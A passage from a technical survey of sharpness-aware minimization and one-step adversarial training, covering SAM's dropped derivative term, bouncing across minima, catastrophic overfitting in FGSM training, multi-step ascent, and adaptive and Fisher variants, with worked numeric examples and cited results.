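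*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) presents a later variant that reduces computation by applying the penalty to only a few layers, chosen during training, and using the ordinary gradient for the rest. The method relies on some layers mattering more than others for generalization.

### The derivative of the perturbation

After its first approximation, SAM's objective is L(w + v) with v = ρu. This is the loss after one ascent step, or the one-step loss for short. Since v depends on w, the chain rule gives its gradient as

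g(w + v) + Jᵀg(w + v),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to w. SAM keeps the first term and drops the second.

If v were the exact maximizer, the second term would be zero, as Danskin's theorem implies. At a maximum on the surface of the ball, the loss gradient points along v. Because v keeps its length ρ as w changes, it can only move at right angles to itself, and therefore at right angles to the gradient.

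SAM's one-step v also keeps its length, but the gradient at w + v generally does not point along it. Let P be the projection onto u, so that I − P removes the part of a vector that lies along u. Then

J = (ρ/‖g‖)(I − P)H.

Substituting g(w + v) ≈ g + ρHu, and noting that I − P removes g completely, gives the dropped term as approximately

(ρ²/‖g‖) H(I − P)Hu.

The derivative term that SAM drops is second-order in ρ, but it is divided by the gradient norm, so it grows as the gradient shrinks. It vanishes when the unit gradient u is an eigenvector of the Hessian H, because Hu then has no component perpendicular to u.

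Training on FGSM examples loses nothing by holding the perturbation fixed during differentiation, because FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient. These signs stay constant under small changes of the weights, except at isolated points where one of them flips, so the derivative of the perturbation is zero almost everywhere. SAM would have the same property if it used an ∞-norm ball, but its usual 2-norm perturbation changes direction continuously as the weights change.

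Foret and colleagues dropped the term to save time, although computing it requires only products of H with vectors. They trained a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and diverged as the network approached convergence, which is consistent with the term's division by ‖g‖. The network trained without the term had the lower test error, for reasons they described as unclear. The comparison covers only one architecture and one dataset.

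### An example with two weights

The loss L = (10w₁² + w₂²)/2 is ten times as curved along w₁ as along w₂. At w = (0.1, 1), the loss is 0.550 and its gradient is (1, 1). The first-order estimate of the highest loss within distance ρ = 0.1 of w is 0.550 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.691. SAM's perturbation is about (0.071, 0.071), which raises the loss to 0.719. The true maximum is 0.725, at a perturbation of about (0.087, 0.049), which has a larger component along w₁ because the loss is more curved in that direction.

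The table compares the gradients at this point and at a second point ten times closer to the minimum.

| | At (0.1, 1) | At (0.01, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| SAM's gradient | (1.707, 1.071) | (0.807, 0.171) |
| SAM's gradient plus the dropped term | (1.932, 1.048) | (3.057, −0.054) |
| Gradient at the true maximizer | (1.872, 1.049) | (1.095, 0.110) |

Because the loss is quadratic, SAM's gradient is also the exact gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. Adding the dropped term to SAM's gradient removes almost two thirds of its error relative to the gradient of the true worst-case loss at the first point, but makes that error nearly seven times as large at the second.

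The reason is visible in the one-step loss, which on a quadratic equals

L + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²uᵀHu.

SAM follows the gradient of the first two terms, and the dropped term is the gradient of the third. In that third term, uᵀHu is the curvature along the gradient. Since H is constant here, uᵀHu can only be reduced by turning the gradient towards a flatter direction. At the second point, following the full derivative does this by shrinking w₁ quickly and slightly increasing w₂. The one-step loss falls, but only because the ascent step now points in a less harmful direction. The curvature in the worst direction is unchanged.

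This may partly explain why Foret and colleagues got worse results with the term. Their experiment does not test this explanation, and a better approximation of the worst case would not necessarily have improved test accuracy.

### Bouncing across a minimum

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the penalty is zero too. But SAM's perturbation does not shrink with the gradient. It still has length ρ just beside the minimum, and the gradient at the perturbed point is far from zero.

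Take L = 5w², with learning rate η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The derivative is 10w, so for positive w one SAM update gives

w − 0.05 × 10(w + 0.1) = 0.5w − 0.05.

For negative w, the last term is +0.05. Starting from w = 1, the weight goes to 0.45, 0.175, 0.0375, −0.031, 0.034, −0.033, and eventually alternates between +0.033 and −0.033. Gradient descent with the same learning rate would halve the weight at every step and converge to zero.

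The jumping comes from a kink in the worst-case loss, not from either of SAM's approximations. In one dimension the ascent step is the exact worst perturbation, and there is no dropped term because v cannot turn. The worst-case loss is 5(|w| + 0.1)², which is lowest at zero and has a kink there because +0.1 and −0.1 tie as the worst perturbation. Gradient steps of a fixed size overshoot the kink. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller, and with η = 0.005 they shrink to ±0.0026.

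Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2023), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove a general version for quadratic losses with any number of weights. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of H. From almost every random starting point, SAM ends by jumping between two points on either side of the minimum, along the most curved direction, each at a distance

ηρλ/(2 − ηλ).

With λ = 10, this gives the example's value of 0.033. Their theorem requires η to be strictly below 1/(2λ), which is 0.05 here. The example's η equals that bound, so the theorem doesn't quite cover it. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves the same limit under the weaker condition that ηλ is below 1.

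To see why the most curved direction wins, consider one update of the gradient along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ. SAM multiplies that component by

1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖g‖.

When ‖g‖ is small, the last term dominates, and it grows with the square of the curvature. Once the jumping has settled, the factor for the largest eigenvalue is −1, so the gradient's component along that eigenvector changes sign at every step but keeps its size. For every smaller eigenvalue, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the component shrinks toward zero. In the two-weight example with η = 0.05, the component along w₂ shrinks by 6.5% per step, while w₁ keeps jumping. The gradient therefore lines up with the top eigenvector of H, where the dropped term vanishes.

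Bartlett and colleagues also show that, for a quadratic, SAM is equivalent to gradient descent on another, non-convex function once the sign of the weights is flipped at every second step. The lowest points of that function correspond to the jumping. SAM does not end up at the minimum of the quadratic, although that minimum solves its original min-max problem.

### Drifting towards lower curvature

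A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM's jumping cannot lead it to a flatter point. In a large network, many sets of weights can fit the training data, and the curvature of the loss varies among them. These sets of weights can form the level floor of a valley. Gradient descent stops when it reaches the floor, while SAM keeps jumping from one side of the valley to the other.

The bouncing moves the weights along the valley. Carried one order further, SAM's gradient is

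g + ρHu + ½ρ²∇(uᵀHu),

where the last derivative holds u fixed and lets only H change with the weights. If u is the top eigenvector, uᵀHu is the largest eigenvalue, so this term pushes the weights towards places where the largest eigenvalue is smaller. The first two terms point across the valley and change sign at each bounce. The third does not change sign when u does, and its effect accumulates. Bartlett and colleagues describe this as gradient descent on the largest eigenvalue, with a smaller step size. It uses information about third derivatives of the loss although SAM computes only two gradients per update.

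*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) illustrates the effect with the loss (xy − 1)², which is zero along the whole curve xy = 1. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on that curve is 2(x² + y²). On the branch where both weights are positive, it is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and reaches its minimum of 4 at (1, 1). Gradient descent and the version of SAM that does not divide by ‖g‖ each stop at a nearby point on the curve. Standard SAM reaches the curve and then moves along it towards (1, 1).

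### Two approximations that correct each other

Wen and colleagues study which minima give the lowest value of each version of SAM's objective when ρ is small. The first-order penalty is zero at every minimum, so the answer depends on the terms of order ρ².

For the original objective, the loss in the worst direction, the term that determines which minima are selected is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H. For the one-step loss it is ½ρ²uᵀHu, which depends on the direction from which the weights approach the minimum. An optimizer that minimized the one-step loss properly would approach along the flattest curved direction, so it would select minima where the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is lowest, even if they were very sharp in other directions. Minimizing the average loss under random perturbations of length ρ selects minima with a small trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Of the three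 objectives, this average is the closest to the PAC-Bayes argument that motivated SAM.

The first approximation alone would therefore make SAM reduce the wrong eigenvalue, but the second prevents this. The term ½ρ²uᵀHu can fall because the weights move to where H is smaller or because u turns towards a flatter direction. SAM's gradient includes only the first effect, since the second is in the derivative that SAM drops. Without the second effect, the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector, so SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue, as the original objective was meant to do.

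Wen and colleagues confirm this on a loss with four weights, F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are positive functions of x₁ and x₂ and F₁ > F₂. All the methods they tried quickly brought x₃ and x₄ close to zero, then changed x₁ and x₂ slowly. SAM with full-batch gradients reached the point where F₁ is smallest. Gradient descent on the one-step loss, with its full derivative, reached the point where F₂ is smallest.

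Their main theorem extends the result to general smooth losses whose minima form a smooth surface, as long as the largest eigenvalue stays separate from the next one. SAM first behaves like gradient descent and comes close to the surface in about ln(1/ρ)/η steps. It then drifts along the surface in a direction that reduces the largest eigenvalue, which takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. Ignoring constants, the two phases take about 30 and 4,000 steps when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

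The theorem holds only when η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η are both small enough, and it gives no explicit threshold for either. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, object that an analysis for vanishing ρ does not suit a method that people run with ρ = 0.05. The second condition is also a problem late in training, because the usual schedules lower the learning rate η towards zero while ρ stays fixed, so ρ/η grows without limit.

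The result also depends on batch size. Wen and colleagues prove that when each gradient comes from a single example, SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue. In practice, people use SAM with batches larger than one example but smaller than the full dataset. The gradient of such a batch need not line up with any particular eigenvector, and neither result applies.

The full-batch theorem also explains flatness better than it explains accuracy. SAM provably reduces the largest eigenvalue when it uses a single perturbation for the whole training set, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this version hardly improves test error. They also found that SAM keeps most of its benefit without the division by ‖g‖ that keeps the weights bouncing. Bartlett and colleagues themselves list the relation between wide minima and performance on new data as the most important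 open problem.

### Stability with small batches

Deng and Pang reach a related conclusion by analyzing the noise in small batches rather than a slow drift along a valley. This noise makes the loss grow from step to step around any minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds a certain bound. Their analysis covers the small batches that Wen and colleagues' theorems leave out.

Deng and Pang's formula depends on strong assumptions. They replace the network with a linear approximation around the minimum and assume that the full gradient is negligible compared with the gradients of individual examples. They also treat Γ, the formula's limit on the gradient norm, as a fixed number. In the full-batch quadratic case, the gradient norm as the weights jump back and forth across the minimum is ηρλ²/(2 − ηλ), which is proportional to ρ. If Γ also grows with ρ in real training, a larger ρ lowers the upper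 bound by less than the formula suggests. Their 900 trained networks are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The linear approximation in the analysis fails when ρ is too large, which is also a reason to limit ρ. Deng and Pang propose a variant of SAM that adjusts ρ during training according to how well the first-order estimate predicts the loss after the ascent step. The variant reached a lower top eigenvalue than SAM with a fixed ρ.

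### How close SAM gets to a minimum

Earlier proofs that SAM converges assumed either that ρ shrinks during training or that the ascent step is not divided by ‖g‖. Si and Yun study the method as people run it, with a fixed ρ and the division. Let β limit how fast the gradient can change, as before. Their results for full gradients depend on the shape of the loss:

- If the loss curves upward at least at some minimum rate in every direction, SAM can reach the minimum, provided the learning rate is chosen to suit the number of steps T. The gap in the loss shrinks roughly as 1/T², whereas gradient descent closes it exponentially fast.
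- If the loss is smooth but not convex, the average squared gradient norm falls to β²ρ² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T.

The 1/T² rate matches the one-weight example. There the jumps are roughly proportional to η in size, so the remaining loss is roughly proportional to η². A run of T steps can use a learning rate of about 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor.

The leftover β²ρ² in the non-convex case reflects a real failure of SAM to reach a stationary point, which Si and Yun demonstrate with a sine wave of period 1.2ρ. When SAM is 0.2ρ from a minimum, its ascent step of length ρ jumps over the neighbouring peak and lands exactly at the next minimum. SAM updates using the gradient there, which is zero, so it stops even though the slope at its actual position is not zero. A smaller learning rate η removes the jumping on a quadratic but does not help here, because the point where SAM stops does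 not depend on η.

The guarantees are even weaker with random batches. Even when the average loss curves upward everywhere, the loss on a single example may curve downward in places, and this can trap SAM when it uses the same batch for both gradients, as it usually does. For strongly convex losses, Si and Yun give an example in which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order ρ². For losses that are only convex, the gap can be arbitrarily large for any ρ. These examples are one-dimensional functions built to make SAM fail, and they do not show that SAM gets stuck this way on real networks.

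Adly and Le extend the analysis to a family of methods in which the ascent step is

v = ρg/‖g‖ˢ, with s between 0 and 1.

Standard SAM has s = 1, and s = 0 removes the division by the gradient norm. For s above zero, the gradient norm provably gets arbitrarily close to (βρ)^(1/s) or falls below it. This level is called a stationarity floor. On the quadratic ½βw² with learning rate 1/β, the gradient norm converges to the floor exactly. With βρ = 0.1, the floor is 0.1 for standard SAM and 0.01 for s = ½. On a quadratic, a smaller learning rate can bring the gradient norm below the floor. In the example with L = 5w², βρ is 1, so the floor is also 1, but the gradient norm settles at 0.33.

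To remove the floor on the gradient norm, Adly and Le shorten the ascent step when the gradient is small. They replace ρ with the smaller of ρ and θ‖g‖ˢ/β, where θ is a constant below 1. This leaves the method unchanged far from a stationary point but makes the ascent step proportional to the gradient near one, and the gradient norm converges to zero. The rule requires a known upper bound on β, which is rarely available for a large network.

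They tested the shortened version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard problem with a long curved valley. Gradient descent brought the gradient norm down to 10⁻⁸ after about 87,000 gradient evaluations, and the shortened version with s = ½ needed about 174,000. Standard SAM's gradient norm was still 0.003 after 800,000. These tests measure only how close each method comes to a stationary point. Shortening the ascent step would probably also stop the drift along a valley floor, since that drift depends on the step staying long when the gradient is small.

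## One ascent step: why it fails for inputs and suffices for weights

Under the ∞-norm, the best single step is the radius times the sign of the gradient, which gives FGSM for inputs and the p = ∞ version of SAM for weights. Training with this one step on inputs can leave a network with no robustness, but SAM's single step on weights gives about the same test accuracy as a more careful search.

### FGSM training and catastrophic overfitting

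FGSM training applies FGSM to each training image and then takes an ordinary training step on the result. Researchers had long dismissed it as ineffective because the resulting networks did not withstand PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. The attack then takes one sign step of size α and clips the result back to the budget.

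The table gives their results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
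| FGSM, random start, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues also trained handwritten-digit classifiers small enough for exact verification, which proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. At a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, verification succeeded for 96.8% of test images after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. So the robustness from one-step training in that setting was not the product of a weak attack.

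The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robustness keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a collapse around epoch 23, when a network's accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have suggested that the network's robustness had doubled.

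### How one step stops finding the worst case

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds by taking the cosine between the input gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine, called the gradient alignment, is 1 for a locally linear loss and close to 0 when the gradients are unrelated. In their network it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, at the same time as the collapse. Before that, the average loss PGD found was never more than 5% above the loss FGSM found.

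A loss with one input coordinate illustrates the failure. Let the loss be 1 + sin(πδ), where the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 1, no higher than for the unaltered input. The worst case is at δ = ½, where the loss is 2. Training on the input at δ = 1 does not directly reduce the loss at δ = ½. FGSM training can therefore reduce the training loss either by making the network robust or by reshaping the loss so that a single step misses the worst case.

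The bending also occurs in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. They also proved that a wide one-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

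### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making PGD's training perturbations also change every pixel by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not necessary.

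They attribute the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. After a random start and clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this is about 7.1. With α = 16, every pixel reaches the limit, so the value is 8, as with plain FGSM, which fits the zero in the table. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step of 8 gave 36.35%. All three runs stopped early, before any collapse.

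With shorter perturbations, training still fails, only at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6, and the random start extended this to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was again zero. In one ImageNet comparison, at a budget of 6, robust accuracy was 20.6% with plain FGSM training but only 0.1% with the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal could be due to chance.

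### Remedies for one-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − gradient alignment).

This keeps the loss close enough to linear for one step to work. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training method | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
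| FGSM | 85.2% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% / 45.1% | 72.2% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% / 47.6% | 58.5% / 28.9% |
| PGD with two steps | 82.2% / 48.4% | 68.7% / 9.9% |
| PGD with ten steps | 81.9% / 50.0% | 60.3% / 33.2% |

AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign figures to 44.5% and 20.6%. GradAlign is hard to recommend at a budget of 8, because it makes FGSM training about three times slower, while two-step PGD needs only one more gradient per update and was slightly more robust. GradAlign is more useful at 16, where two-step PGD training also collapsed in some runs. Catastrophic overfitting can thus occur even with more than one step, whenever the inner search is too crude for the budget.

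Penalizing the length of the input gradient instead of its change in direction also prevented collapse at a budget of 8. At 16 it was unreliable, and robust accuracy averaged 13.6% and varied widely between runs. A short gradient at x does not guarantee that the gradient points the same way at other points within the budget.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes multi-step PGD training as the standard and catastrophic overfitting as still the main obstacle to adversarial training that uses less compute. *SORA* (2026) groups many of the newer remedies for this overfitting by whether they add randomness or adapt the step size during training. Other methods start each image's perturbation from the one saved in earlier epochs, which spreads a multi-step search across training.

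You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the one-step search alone and change the loss. Let z be the network's scores for the unaltered image and z′ its scores for the altered one. Let p be the probabilities computed from z, and let y be the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to them is at most ½. It follows that

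L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·(p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

You and Lee train on the right-hand side of the bound. In one version, they gradually shift to the ordinary adversarial loss during training, because the bound can be too pessimistic once the network is fairly robust. They report that adding the bound to existing one-step methods significantly improves robustness and adds little training time.

The bound applies only to the perturbation the search found, so it does not limit the loss at a worse one the search missed. It may still discourage the kind of bending that precedes a collapse. Suppose an image has scores of (2, 0) for two classes, and the first class is correct. If the FGSM perturbation changes the scores to (4, −2), the ordinary loss falls from 0.127 to 0.002, so it does not penalize the change. But the bound rises to 1.65, because it penalizes large changes in the scores even when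 they favour the correct answer.

### More ascent steps in SAM

The corresponding experiment for weights divides SAM's ascent into N steps of length ρ/N and recomputes the gradient after each. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet 20 times for each of several values of N. On CIFAR-10, the average test error was 2.77% with either one step or five. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.72% with one step and 16.60% with five, a small but statistically significant improvement. For most of training, one step raised the loss nearly as much as several did, but near convergence the gap widened.

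Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Multi-step Ascent in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined what the extra steps change. They trained networks with one, two and three ascent steps, then measured each network's training loss at perturbations found with various numbers of steps. The results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 are:

| Training method | Loss at w | Loss after one ascent step | Loss after five ascent steps |
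|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, one step | 0.166 | 0.744 | 1.416 |
| SAM, two steps | 0.226 | 0.810 | 1.280 |
| SAM, three steps | 0.251 | 0.816 | 1.262 |

Each method does best against the kind of perturbation it trained on. One-step SAM has the lowest loss after one step and the highest after five. This resembles what happens to FGSM training, but it is much milder than a collapse, since training with three steps lowers the five-step loss by only 11%. Extra steps also did not improve test accuracy on CIFAR-100, where two steps gave 84.91% and one step gave 85.44% at the best radius for one-step SAM. On ImageNet, two steps were slightly better, at 77.1% against 76.9%.

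Tiwary and Aananth claim that extra ascent steps lead to sharper solutions, but they measured sharpness with a single ascent step, which favours one-step training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one, two, three and five steps. One-step training gave about half the sharpness of the others, with almost identical accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' table, the order reverses when the measurement uses five steps.

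Tiwary and Aananth suggest that one-step SAM works because its perturbation always has the full length ρ, whereas a path of several steps can curve and end closer to w. This explanation looks doubtful because Kim and colleagues define their multi-step perturbation by rescaling it to length ρ, and the extra steps still did not help on CIFAR.

Kim and colleagues suspected instead that the gradient after several steps is too specialized to reduce the loss at w. They therefore averaged the gradients from all the perturbed points along the path, which needs no extra gradient computations. With two steps, this raised accuracy to 85.87% on CIFAR-100 and 77.9% on ImageNet. *Lookbehind-SAM* (Mordido, Malviya and colleagues, 2023) also combines several ascent steps with a way to reduce the variance of the resulting update.

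### A closer approximation to the worst case

*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* gives a geometric reason why extra ascent steps can fail to help. After one step, the gradient that SAM applies at w usually points towards the region of highest loss more accurately than the ordinary gradient does. After several steps, the path may have curved, and the final gradient may be a poor guide to the loss around w.

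In the earlier two-weight example, SAM's single ascent step from (0.1, 1) along the ordinary gradient falls slightly short of the true maximum of 0.725. Moving the same distance along SAM's gradient instead matches that maximum to three decimal places.

The proposed method, XSAM, searches for the worst direction explicitly:

1. Take one or more ascent steps from w.
2. Form the plane that contains the direction from w to the final point and the direction of the gradient there.
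3. Measure the loss at 20 to 40 points in this plane, all at a fixed distance from w, and choose the direction with the highest loss.
4. Move w the opposite way, with a step scaled by the length of the gradient at the final point.

The best angle within the plane changes slowly, so XSAM searches for it only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM. The table gives test accuracy on that task. Every method uses the same step length, and each of the k ascent steps has length ρ/k.

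| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 80.93% | 80.91% | 80.65% |
| Kim and colleagues' averaging | 80.93% | 81.18% | 81.01% |
| XSAM | 81.27% | 81.44% | 81.37% |

Ordinary training reached 78.55%, so SAM's single step accounts for most of the improvement, and the better search adds 0.3 to 0.5 points. On ImageNet, XSAM reached 77.22% and SAM 77.04%. The averaging method gained less here than in Kim and colleagues' own experiments.

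*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* states that applying the gradient from the estimated maximum may not reduce the worst-case loss. This is correct for an approximate maximum, but at a unique exact maximum on the surface of the ball, the gradient points along v, so the SAM and XSAM rules give the same direction. The methods differ only because neither finds the exact maximum.

### Comparing the errors in the two spaces

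SAM may succeed because its perturbations are relatively small. An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8 out of 255 changes each pixel by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight perturbation of length 0.05, spread evenly over 36 million weights, would change each weight by about 0.000008.

Yet SAM's single step is less accurate than FGSM's. Before catastrophic overfitting, PGD reached a loss at most 5% higher than FGSM did. In Kim and colleagues' one-step networks, five ascent steps reached a loss 34% higher than one step on CIFAR-10 and 90% higher on CIFAR-100. The weight gradients also change more than the input gradients. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the weight gradients at w and at SAM's perturbed point was 0.47, while the input gradients had an alignment of 0.95 before catastrophic overfitting. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different networks and data, and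 input alignment uses a random point instead of an ascent point. But the differences are large, and they fit the fact that near a minimum the slope is small and curvature dominates, so the loss is not close to linear even when each weight changes little.

The radius still matters in weight space. When Kim and colleagues increased ρ from 0.1 to 0.5, the cosine between the gradients after one and two ascent steps fell from 0.93 to about 0.6. They also trained with radii up to 3.0, where SAM was less stable than the averaging method with either one or two ascent steps.

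The choice of norm does not explain the difference either. In Foret and colleagues' experiments, even the p = ∞ version of SAM, the direct counterpart of FGSM training, did better than random weight perturbations.

Sharing a perturbation across examples may also protect SAM. FGSM gives each image its own perturbation, and a network might learn to handle those changes without becoming robust to others. With one v for a whole group, the network would have to do this for many examples at once. The evidence is indirect. Making the groups smaller generally improves SAM's test accuracy, so less sharing does not cause an obvious failure. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports that computing v from a fifth of the batch worked as well as using all of it, but computing v from a different batch removed SAM's entire benefit. Even a shared perturbation therefore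 has to suit the current training examples. A direct test would reduce the group size to one example and check whether the multi-step loss rises sharply while the one-step loss stays low. Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps but not the group size.

The best-supported explanation is that researchers judge the two methods differently. They test FGSM training with a stronger attack than the one used in training, but judge SAM by its accuracy with unperturbed weights. FGSM training would also look successful if judged only by accuracy on clean inputs. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the collapsed network trained without a random start had 85.18% clean accuracy, higher than the 82.46% from PGD training. One-step SAM, in turn, looks worse under a stronger attack on its weights than it does on test accuracy, since its loss after five ascent steps on CIFAR-100 is higher than that of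 networks trained with more steps.

The difference in standards cannot be the whole explanation, because one-step SAM does not collapse even when measured with five steps. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, its loss is somewhat higher than that of multi-step SAM, whereas FGSM training can lose all its robustness within an epoch. Sharing may explain the rest. Another possible explanation is that SAM has to keep the loss low around only one set of weights, while FGSM training has to do so around every image. These experiments do not distinguish between the two.

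## The shape of the perturbation set: adaptive and Fisher SAM

SAM searches for the worst perturbation within a ball that lets every weight change by the same absolute amount, whether the weight is 10 or 0.1. As a result, two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness, even if the search is exact.

### One function, many values of sharpness

The output of a ReLU doubles when its input doubles. A network's outputs therefore stay the same if the weights into a hidden unit are multiplied by 10 and the weights out of it are divided by 10. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that such rescaling can make the top eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is nonzero.

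The network f(x) = w₁w₂x has no ReLU but allows the same rescaling. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. If c > 0 is the slope of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂, the gradient g is (cw₂, cw₁). In the table, |w|g is each weight's absolute value times its gradient coordinate.

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| g | (c, c) | (0.1c, 10c) |
| Length of g | 1.41c | 10.0c |
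| \|w\|g | (c, c) | (c, c) |
| Length of \|w\|g | 1.41c | 1.41c |

The gradient-norm penalty ρ‖g‖ is thus about seven times as large at the second point. The gap is wider at a minimum. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the top eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at the first point and 100 at the second. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.011 at the first point and 0.50 at the second, where the ball includes (10, 0), at which the network outputs zero for every input.

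Measuring sharpness in more than one direction does not solve the problem, because rescaling a deep network can make many Hessian eigenvalues large at once. Measuring the volume of the region where the loss stays low also fails. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network, so all minima count as equally flat.

Their argument shows what rescaling can do but doesn't establish which minima training reaches. In the two-weight example, rescaling cannot bring the top eigenvalue below 2, and the usual penalty on large weights also favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well tended to be flatter. But a difference in sharpness between two trained networks may still partly reflect how their weights are scaled.

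### Adaptive SAM

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, measure each weight's change relative to the weight's own size, so the perturbation set becomes

‖v/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. Writing v = |w|u turns this set into an ordinary ball, ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the linear estimate of the rise in the loss into u·(|w|g). The best u is |w|g rescaled to length ρ, which gives

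v = ρw²g / ‖|w|g‖

and a rise of ρ‖|w|g‖. With ρ = 0.1, this perturbation raises both weights by 7.07% at either point of the example, so the product goes from 1 to 1.146 in both cases.

The invariance also holds for the exact worst case. Suppose that multiplying the weights by positive factors a never changes the loss. Then the change v at w and the change av at aw lead to the same loss, because a(w + v) = aw + av, and they have the same relative size. The two perturbation sets therefore match point for point, and the maximum loss is the same over both.

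Only the sharpness is invariant, because adaptive SAM still descends with an ordinary gradient step. That step changes the product w₁w₂ about 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to |w| (0.01 on CIFAR) for stability, which makes the invariance approximate. Without the constant, a weight at exactly zero could not be perturbed.

A fixed radius can also stop training. Kwon and colleagues minimize |w₁ReLU(w₂) − 0.04| starting from (w₁, w₂) = (0.3, 0.033), and SAM with ρ = 0.05 never reaches a minimum. Its ascent step lowers w₂ by almost 0.05, making it negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, so the gradient at the perturbed point is zero and the weights do not move. Adaptive SAM lowers each weight by a fraction ρ/√2 of its size, so w₂ stays positive for any ρ below √2.

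### Fisher SAM

In *Fisher SAM*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2022) object that a weight's size is an arbitrary guide to how far it should move. Their example is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Adaptive SAM barely perturbs μ when μ is close to zero, although zero is not a special value for a mean. The perturbation should instead depend on how much a change in μ alters the distribution, which is determined by σ.

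They therefore measure distance by the change in the network's predictions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, averaged over inputs. For a small change v it is proportional to vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, take the gradient s of the log-probability of a label, form the matrix ssᵀ, and average it over inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The perturbation set is

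vᵀFv ≤ ρ²,

and writing v = F^(−1/2)u turns it into a ball again. The best linear step is

v = ρF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g).

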